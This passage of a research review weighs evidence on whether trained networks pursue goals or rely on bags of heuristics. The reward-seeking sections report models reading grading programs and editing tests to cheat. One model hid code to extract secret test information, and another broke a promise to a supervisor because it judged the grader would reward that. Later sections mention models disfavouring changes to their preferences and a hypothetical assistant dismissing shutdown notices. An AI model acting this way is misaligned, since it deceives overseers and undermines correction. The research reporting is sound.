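The researchers could also redirect the network by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. The network then often went towards the matching part of the maze. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it gave each step of the direct route to the chosen square a probability of 0.647 on average. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695. Because errors accumulate, even at 0.695 per step the chance of walking a ten-step route without deviating is under 3%. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network was hardest to redirect to squares far from the route to the corner.

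A new goal or a false belief about where the cheese is would explain this equally well. Another of their experiments supports the false-belief explanation. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations often made it behave as if the cheese were not there. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. If the vector reduced how much the network valued cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

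A similar vector for the top-right corner is a slightly better candidate for part of a goal. Adding it drew the network further into the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going there. But if the vector simply measured that priority, subtracting it should have weakened the network's attraction to the corner, and it did not.

The researchers conclude that the network has "multiple, context-dependent goals". A single objective could produce similar behaviour if it valued both the cheese and the corner and gave less weight to distant rewards. But for an agent with that objective, the number of steps to the cheese would matter and the straight-line distance through the walls would not. Straight-line distance helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the network pursues cheese partly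 because it is close in a straight line. This evidence is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%.

The competing attractions fit goal reductionism, the view that when we talk about goals we are only classifying patterns of behaviour. The cheese channels fit that view less well, because they are part of the network and help explain what it pursues. But nobody has shown that this network plans. Two learned tendencies, to approach nearby cheese and to go up and right, might account for most of what it does.

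### Preferences left over from earlier training

The maze network's attraction to the corner came from a coincidence in its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them in a second stage with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

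To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training did not require this coherence, because these agents had only seen one object at a time.

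Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new goal's other feature gained less value than it would have without the overlap.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level. In a simplified version, each of the goal's features gains

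(T − V) × k / K

where T is the fixed level, V is the goal's value before training, k is how strongly the network responds to that feature, and K is the total of k over the goal's features. For an invented example, let T be 10, with k = 4 for any shape and k = 1 for any colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 8 and "red" a value of 2. If the second goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 8 more. "Ring" gains 6.4 and "red" rises to 3.6, while "cross" keeps its 8. The red cross is now worth 11.6 and the red ring 10, so the agent would choose its old goal about 83% of the time.

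The full model, which used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, predicted choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals an agent has trained on. All the agents had the same type of network and played the same kind of maze game, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

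The study's scores describe behaviour, and the researchers did not look for them inside the networks. A collection of heuristics that drew an agent strongly towards crosses and weakly towards red things would produce the same scores. The second stage of training was also as long as the first, so the agents' success at it doesn't show that they kept their navigation skills and only changed goals. The study does suggest that if a network has an objective, that objective may be a mixture left by its whole training history.

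### Models that aim for what the grader rewards

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output. A model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so habits that happen to score well do not count.

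Some of the evidence comes from what models write in their reasoning. Two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run that had no safety training, wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. But a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action, and a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

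Behaviour gives evidence even when a model writes nothing about its reasons. On the same tasks, the two versions looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Hiding code in this way is hard to explain except as an attempt to get a better score. Reading a grading program is more ambiguous, because a model might read every file out of habit.

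The evidence from inside models comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Steering Claude Fable 5 against a representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the representation affects what the model does, although disrupting a model can lower its reward for other reasons.

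### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues built their own test around changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used single quotation marks:

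Δ = logit R(grader wants single, users want double) − logit R(grader wants double, users want single)

R is the rate of single quotation marks, and "logit" means log-odds. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference. The two preferences must conflict for the test to work, because if the documents described only the grader, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and follow the grader's preference to help them.

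Over the o3 training run, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the grader was not one of the parties, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at acting on what the documents told them. The increase varied in size and was clearest on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

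A similar experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the training mainly made it keep the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty.

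In one transcript, the late version writes that it could admit it cannot complete the task, that the grader would fail it for this, and that it will instead make the promise and break it. This is a written comparison of two actions by their predicted results, based on a prediction about an overseer. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often such comparisons happen or whether they determine what the model does.

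To check that their test could identify a model's real target, the researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right target, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Planted goals like these are weak evidence about ordinary training. The researchers kept only examples in which the model served the chosen party, then had it rewrite its reasoning to say that its own aim was to please that party. Recovering the goal shows that the test works, but not that a model would acquire such a goal without this filtering and rewriting. Højmark and colleagues also think that so little training probably instilled "surface-level patterns rather than deep preferences".

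Two models from Redwood Research were trained in a more ordinary way, without examples of pleasing a grader. They learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that graded them. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively. The documents did not mention the models' cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

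The researchers changed the models' beliefs about what earns reward, which in the café example corresponds to changing where the models think the café is. The models' behaviour often changed to match, which suggests that a preference for the grader's approval stayed in place. This is better evidence of a stable objective than the maze network offers, because the preference affected both coding style and honesty. But nobody changed the preference while leaving the models' skills intact. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Most of the tasks were also short programming exercises.

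### Coherent preferences in larger models

Reward-seeking concerns one possible objective. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them choose one. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome:

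P(x rather than y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both have σ = 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of groups. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results, which it would equal for an expected-utility maximizer.

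Developers presumably did not intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also had models rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and larger models rated the reversal of a strong preference less favourably than smaller ones did. This resembles the ideal agent's reason for protecting its utility function, but the researchers say it does not show current models actively resisting changes. People also dislike the idea of losing their values, and a model could have learned to express that attitude from their writing.

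Some evidence suggests that these preferences exist inside the models and extend beyond multiple-choice questions. Simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, with higher accuracy in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

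However, the probes show only that the activations contain the information, and a model that names a painting to save is still answering a question about preferences. A model could learn to rate outcomes consistently without the ratings affecting what it does in other tasks.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

The ideal agent's utility function determines what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences of language models have a similar effect. Using the method from *Utility Engineering* on seven newer models, they again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate text. Each prompt named an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, and said that a sponsor would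 fund it if the model's work won a competition.

Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, with a margin of error that includes 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better work when told directly how important it was to perform well. This instruction improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, and work done with it won 76.8% of comparisons.

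The consequences did matter in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. The models then produced worse work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from prompts that offered no outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful content rather than the effect of a general ranking of outcomes.

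This is strong evidence against assuming that a coherent ranking motivates a model, but it does not show that models have no motivating preferences. A model may have no reason to believe that a sponsor mentioned in a prompt exists. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because they expected the models to disbelieve such claims in a prompt or treat them as a test. A fairer experiment would combine the two methods: researchers could use training documents to convince a model that good work leads to an outcome it ranks highly, then see whether its work improves.

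The preferences that models attribute to other people may be less coherent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates departed from this kind of consistency, and no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences, but it suggests that judgments can agree on the order of outcomes while disagreeing about how much better one is than another, which matters for an agent that must weigh gains against risks.

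### Consistent wrong aims or scattered errors

If capable models pursued mistaken goals, their failures should tend to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by giving them the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

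They tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because even on the same question, errors were less consistent in the attempts with longer reasoning, although accuracy was similar. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

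Hägele and colleagues studied learned optimizers more directly by training networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

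The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess at the hardest questions, and the guesses will vary between attempts. This variance reflects what the student does not know and is not evidence about whether the student has a stable goal. A consistent error can likewise come from a false belief instead of a wrong aim. Most of the tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues say that the training objectives were probably not badly mistaken. They expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. The o3 experiment may be an example, since the late version's promise-breaking followed its beliefs about the grader very consistently.

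The coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering* are also compatible with inconsistent behaviour, partly because *Utility Engineering* averaged many short answers to each question. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. A model that acts in the world usually gets one long attempt and may not be able to undo its mistakes. Averaging doesn't fully explain the coherence, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also answered more consistently when the wording of a choice changed. But a model that ranks outcomes consistently may not consistently pursue the one it ranks highest. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about its own disconnection, it gave a different response almost every time.

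### Which properties these studies show

The maze network represents where the cheese is, and this representation affects its choices. This falls short of properties 1 and 2 because the cheese's location is a fact about the present maze, not a future action or outcome. The experiments give little evidence of a separable objective (property 4), since the successful edits seem to change what the network perceives.

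The late version of o3 provides the best evidence for property 4, because its beliefs about the grader redirected its behaviour in several kinds of task. This evidence is still indirect, since nobody has found the criterion inside the model, replaced it and seen the model use the same skills for a new goal. The coherent rankings in other models are weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that they motivate ordinary work.

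The reward-seeking results also support part of property 5, since these models have beliefs about their overseers and act on those beliefs. In at least one transcript, a model compares options (property 3) based on what the grader would do. Resistance to correction requires this combination, but a model that prefers the grader's approval need not resist, because it has a reason to accept correction whenever it believes the grader rewards accepting it. Its behavior if it believed that no grader was watching, or that it could influence the grader, would depend on why it wants approval.

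## Evidence that networks rely on bags of heuristics

Nobody has explained step by step how a language model chooses between pleasing a grader and pleasing a user, but researchers have come much closer to full explanations of how networks do simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and keeping track of a game board. Several of these researchers report finding a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules whose effects add up, with no single general algorithm. Their findings are the most direct experimental support for premise D2, that trained networks respond by applying learned rules without comparing outcomes.

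### How narrow rules can give an exact answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like column addition, or by memorizing answers. They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68, and concluded that the models do neither.

Patching in activations from other problems showed which parts of the network mattered. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, the equals sign. From about the middle of the network onwards, individual neurons raise the scores of possible answers. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer, with one activation and a fixed effect on the output. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer when average activations replaced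 the rest of the network. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active in subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, to particular digits or to two equal numbers.

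Such rules can combine to single out an answer. For example, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 could act alongside two invented neurons of types the researchers found, one for results ending in 8 and one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each neuron adds one point to every number that fits its rule, only 158 gets three points, and it is the correct answer to 226 − 68. No neuron has to work out the exact difference. The approximate sizes of the two numbers place the result in the range, and their last digits show that it ends in 8.

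The researchers then tested whether the model depends on these rules. They chose one rule, such as the one for an even first number, and set all its neurons to zero. Accuracy had been about 95%. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the rule, and usually by less on other problems. Some accuracy should remain if several rules support each answer. Next, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which rules should apply, and removed neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer left almost no correct answers. The same was true at every earlier stage of training they examined, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

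The 96% figure is for a circuit that includes whole layers, so it shows where the model does arithmetic, not how much of the arithmetic simple rules explain. A neuron also counted as following a rule if 60% of the problems that activated it most fitted that rule, so it may do other things as well. The explanation also predicts the model's mistakes poorly. According to their rules, more of the neurons should apply, on average, to the problems the model gets wrong than to the ones it gets right, and their total support for the correct answer is only slightly lower on the problems it gets wrong.

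### Addition by turning a dial

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, also found that it adds by combining memorized facts with rough estimates of the answer's size. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, an estimate between 88 and 97 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. Neither part is a general method of addition, but together they are one if the model has memorized the last digit for every pair of digits and its estimate always narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers that include it.

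Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a more unified algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their account, the models represent a number a by its size and its position on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is how far one must count to return to the same point on a circle. When T is 10, each step of 1 is a 36° turn, so numbers with the same last digit share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix.

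A network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Each step on this circle is only 3.6°, so a small error in the angle could give a neighbouring number. The other circles help rule out such mistakes.

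To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's real activations for a number with a fitted helix. The helix raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not find the exact steps that build the helix for the sum. They also accept that this algorithm may be one of several working together, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

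### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies examined nearly the same models, and their findings are more compatible than their conclusions. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 responds once every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads a position on the circle with T = 10. Removing the neuron would damage the model's arithmetic under either interpretation, so the ablations don't show which is correct.

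Researchers still dispute whether the neurons work independently or share a common representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results favour a shared representation for addition. Their evidence is weaker for division, multiplication and a simple equation, where the helix carried less of the relevant information than a general statistical summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

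Later work also supports a shared mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could move halfway around it. For the addition, it uses the same circles as for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none with a period of 12. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes this as an efficient reuse of existing machinery within a single forward pass. A procedure that serves several tasks is hard to describe as a bag of unrelated rules.

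Other researchers still find accounts based on heuristics useful. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described handle arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code alike. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' comparisons of measurements as a weighted combination of simple cues. A cue that favours the larger number would wrongly rank 900 grams above 2 kilograms, while one that favours the larger unit would rank them correctly. The paper cautions that this account is a simplified description of a model's answers and does not uniquely identify the mechanism behind them.

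The finding that many neurons respond to simple numerical patterns has therefore held up better than the claim that no algorithm connects them, which now looks doubtful for addition in Llama.

### One task, several algorithms

Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to the next. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when counting to 12. Their networks counted to 59. Some learned to add angles, the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. Others averaged the positions of the two numbers on the circle and determined which slice the midpoint fell in. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm.

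The algorithms give each possible answer c a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct answer. But in the Pizza algorithm, all scores shrink to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, so the algorithm cannot tell that the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

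One network made up for this by running several copies of the algorithm on circles that arranged the numbers differently. It got 32.8% of problems right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. It is debatable whether this network has an algorithm or a bag of heuristics, because it combines several unreliable copies of the same algorithm.

Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, while those with weaker attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues think some networks may mix the two. Only about 34% of their one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of their networks with two to four layers. The rest learned other methods, which they left for future study.

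All these networks learned the same task, many of them perfectly, so their answers on that task cannot show which method they use. This is a problem for anyone who generalizes from a few networks to argue either that networks are bags of heuristics or that they search. Defenders of both D2 and O2 need evidence from many architectures and training runs.

### Tracking a board with local rules

In Othello, players take turns placing tiles on a board. Each new tile must trap a line of the opponent's tiles between itself and another of the player's tiles, and the trapped tiles then become the player's. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. Its input doesn't include the board, but probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". Changing this internal board also changes which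 moves the network predicts are legal.

The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the network tracks the board mostly with local rules, rather than by updating it after each move as a programmer would. One neuron implements this rule: if a player has just placed a tile on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The guess is reasonable because the new tile must have trapped at least one opposing tile, and these squares lie in a line beside it. Another neuron blocks the rule if B4 is empty. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

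The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The network's estimate of who owns a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

Other neurons detect arrangements of tiles that make a move legal. Neurons in three layers recognized 75.2% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though the change for other squares was far smaller, at 0.03%. The small effects suggest that many neurons contribute to each prediction. Something else could also contribute, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that the network has a compact algorithm as well.

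A commenter on the post gave a good reason why this network might need local rules. It computes the board after each move layer by layer, and finishes all of these boards at about the same depth. The board after move 20 is therefore not ready in time to be the starting point for the board after move 21. Since the network cannot update a finished board one move at a time, a bag of heuristics may be close to the best method available to it. This limits how far results from Othello-GPT apply to other networks. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, keeps its memory between moves, and it learned to construct and discard plans.

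### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for heuristics by testing how networks generalize when they learn something new, without examining neurons. If a network has learned the laws behind its data, it should need only a little training on a related task to apply them there.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. The network predicted forces badly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different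 meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had many task-specific heuristics. The result shows that excellent predictions do not require knowledge of the underlying law, as Kepler had already shown by predicting orbits accurately before Newton explained them. But the force test may be harder than it looks. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so training a network to predict orbits does little to make it represent a planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force. Fitting formulas to poor predictions might also produce a different formula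 for each sample even if the network used a single method.

Their Othello experiments do not have this problem, because which moves are legal depends on the board. The researchers gave each board a random label, trained networks on a small number of labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to games that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

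This is compatible with the successful probes on Othello-GPT, because a network's activations can encode the board state even if the network does not rely on it when learning a new task.

### From heuristics to dissolution

D2 is about how networks choose, but none of these tasks involves choosing an action for its results. The sum 36 + 59 has one right answer regardless of anyone's goals. Othello-GPT was trained on random legal moves, so its training did not favor winning moves over losing ones. Comparing outcomes would not have helped with either task, and the optimizer reply does not imply that networks would learn to do it there.

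Heuristics can also be part of a system that searches. In the formula argmax over a of U(f(s, a)), f predicts the outcome of each action, and a bag of heuristics could make those predictions. Chess is a better test because it rewards foresight. Jenner and colleagues presented look-ahead and "collections of simple heuristics" as rival explanations of how a network might play. Leela seems to have both, and its heuristics sometimes override its look-ahead.

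Researchers who examine a network neuron by neuron can also easily mistake an algorithm for a bag of heuristics. An exact method of addition can consist of parts that each respond to a narrow pattern, just as a search program consists of steps that do not search. To show that a network has no algorithm, researchers have to show that its simple parts don't form one when combined.

The findings bear more directly on one step in the case for optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours compact algorithms and is therefore likely to find a general search procedure. Addition has a short general algorithm, so if models had learned thousands of separate rules for it instead, that would count against this step. The evidence for a shared, reusable mechanism in Llama makes this objection weaker than it seemed in 2024. In Othello-GPT, the limits of the architecture may explain why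 the network learned local rules. The researchers also note that the network is large for such a simple task, so it had plenty of room to store them.

### When a bag of heuristics acts like a goal-seeker

A network that chooses its actions by heuristics alone may still pursue something like a goal, because a modest number of rules can cover a large number of situations. For example, 7 rules can give a whole number's remainder after division by 7, 11 more can give its remainder after division by 11, and another 13 can give its remainder after division by 13. Together these 31 rules distinguish all 1,001 whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. Rules for action can combine in a similar way.

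The hypothetical lunar lander steered competently towards red ground with only three rules. A system with thousands of rules might reach its usual target in most situations, including many that did not occur in training. Some of its rules could also obstruct correction, like the office assistant's habit of dismissing shutdown notices.

A defender of the dissolution argument can answer that a bag of heuristics fails outside its training range in ways that a true optimizer would not, and that researchers can measure the difference. The lander's rules, for example, would not cover a broken thruster.

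A drop in performance on unfamiliar problems is not enough to show that a network relies on a bag of heuristics, because systems that plan also fail if they have a false belief or run out of capacity. The Sokoban agent, for example, failed on larger boards until researchers strengthened some of its weights.

A better test would look at how widely a network's behaviour changes when it learns one new fact. Suppose researchers changed Sokoban so that each push moved a box two squares. They could train an agent briefly on single pushes and then test it on complete levels. An agent that plans by predicting pushes should change its routes everywhere, while a bag of heuristics should mostly keep its old habits. One possible measure is

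T = (after − before) / (search − before)

where "before" and "after" are the shares of levels the agent solves before and after this brief training, and "search" is the share solved by an ordinary search program that knows the new rule. If these are 10%, 24% and 80%, then T = 14/70 = 0.2, so the agent has gained a fifth of what it could have gained by planning with the new rule. A low T could also mean that the training failed to change the agent's predictions about pushes, so researchers would need to check those separately. Vafa and colleagues' method is similar in spirit, but they applied it to predictions rather than to actions.

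Even a clear result in the defender's favour would be reassuring only about situations outside the training range. Developers already train language models on tasks with automated graders and on text about overseers and shutdown, so a model could have learned heuristics for some situations where people would want to correct it.

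## How well the findings discriminate between the views

A finding favors one view over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that view is true. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the finding if one view is true by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds between the views by this ratio gives the new odds. The same finding can have a large ratio for one pair of views and a ratio near 1 for another.

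### Likelihood ratios for two findings

The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The optimizer view is that training tends to produce networks that search for ways to achieve a learned objective. Moderate dissolution allows search as a local tool, and strong dissolution rules it out.

| Finding | Optimizer view | Moderate dissolution | Strong dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
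| A planner in a Sokoban network | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| A bag of heuristics in arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One component that ranks outcomes across unrelated tasks | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For the Sokoban planner, the likelihood ratio between the optimizer view and strong dissolution is 0.9/0.05 = 18. Between the optimizer view and moderate dissolution, it is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If each view starts with a probability of one third, the finding raises the optimizer view to about 55% and moderate dissolution to about 42%, and lowers strong dissolution to about 3%.

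The ratio of 18 depends mostly on the 0.05. If training never produces search, any report of a planner is wrong, so 0.05 is the chance that researchers would mistake a network without search for a planner. If that chance were 0.3, the ratio would fall to 3.

The arithmetic finding is much weaker evidence, because adding two numbers involves no choice between actions. The finding is least likely under the optimizer view, which rests partly on the claim that training favours compact, general algorithms. The likelihood ratio between strong dissolution and the optimizer view is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Applying it after the Sokoban finding leaves the three views at about 47%, 49% and 4%. Researchers also dispute whether language models add with a bag of heuristics, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

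Nobody has reported the finding in the last row. It would favour the optimizer view over the moderate form by 10 to 1, far more than either of the other findings. A search that failed to find such a component would favour the moderate form by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.97/0.7).

Multiplying the ratios from every study would also be wrong. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all studied look-ahead in Leela, using similar methods. If those methods are misleading in one study, they are probably misleading in the others. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 18, would have a combined ratio of 324, but the combined ratio for two studies of the same network should be much lower.

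### Researchers looked where planning was likely

Jenner and colleagues kept only the 2.5% of their chess puzzles that were most likely to need look-ahead. Their results are compatible with Leela looking ahead in just that 2.5%, or in every puzzle, including the ones they discarded.

This matters mainly for choosing between the optimizer view and the moderate form. Search exists under both, but they differ on how common and how general it is. It matters little for the strong form, which any real case of search refutes.

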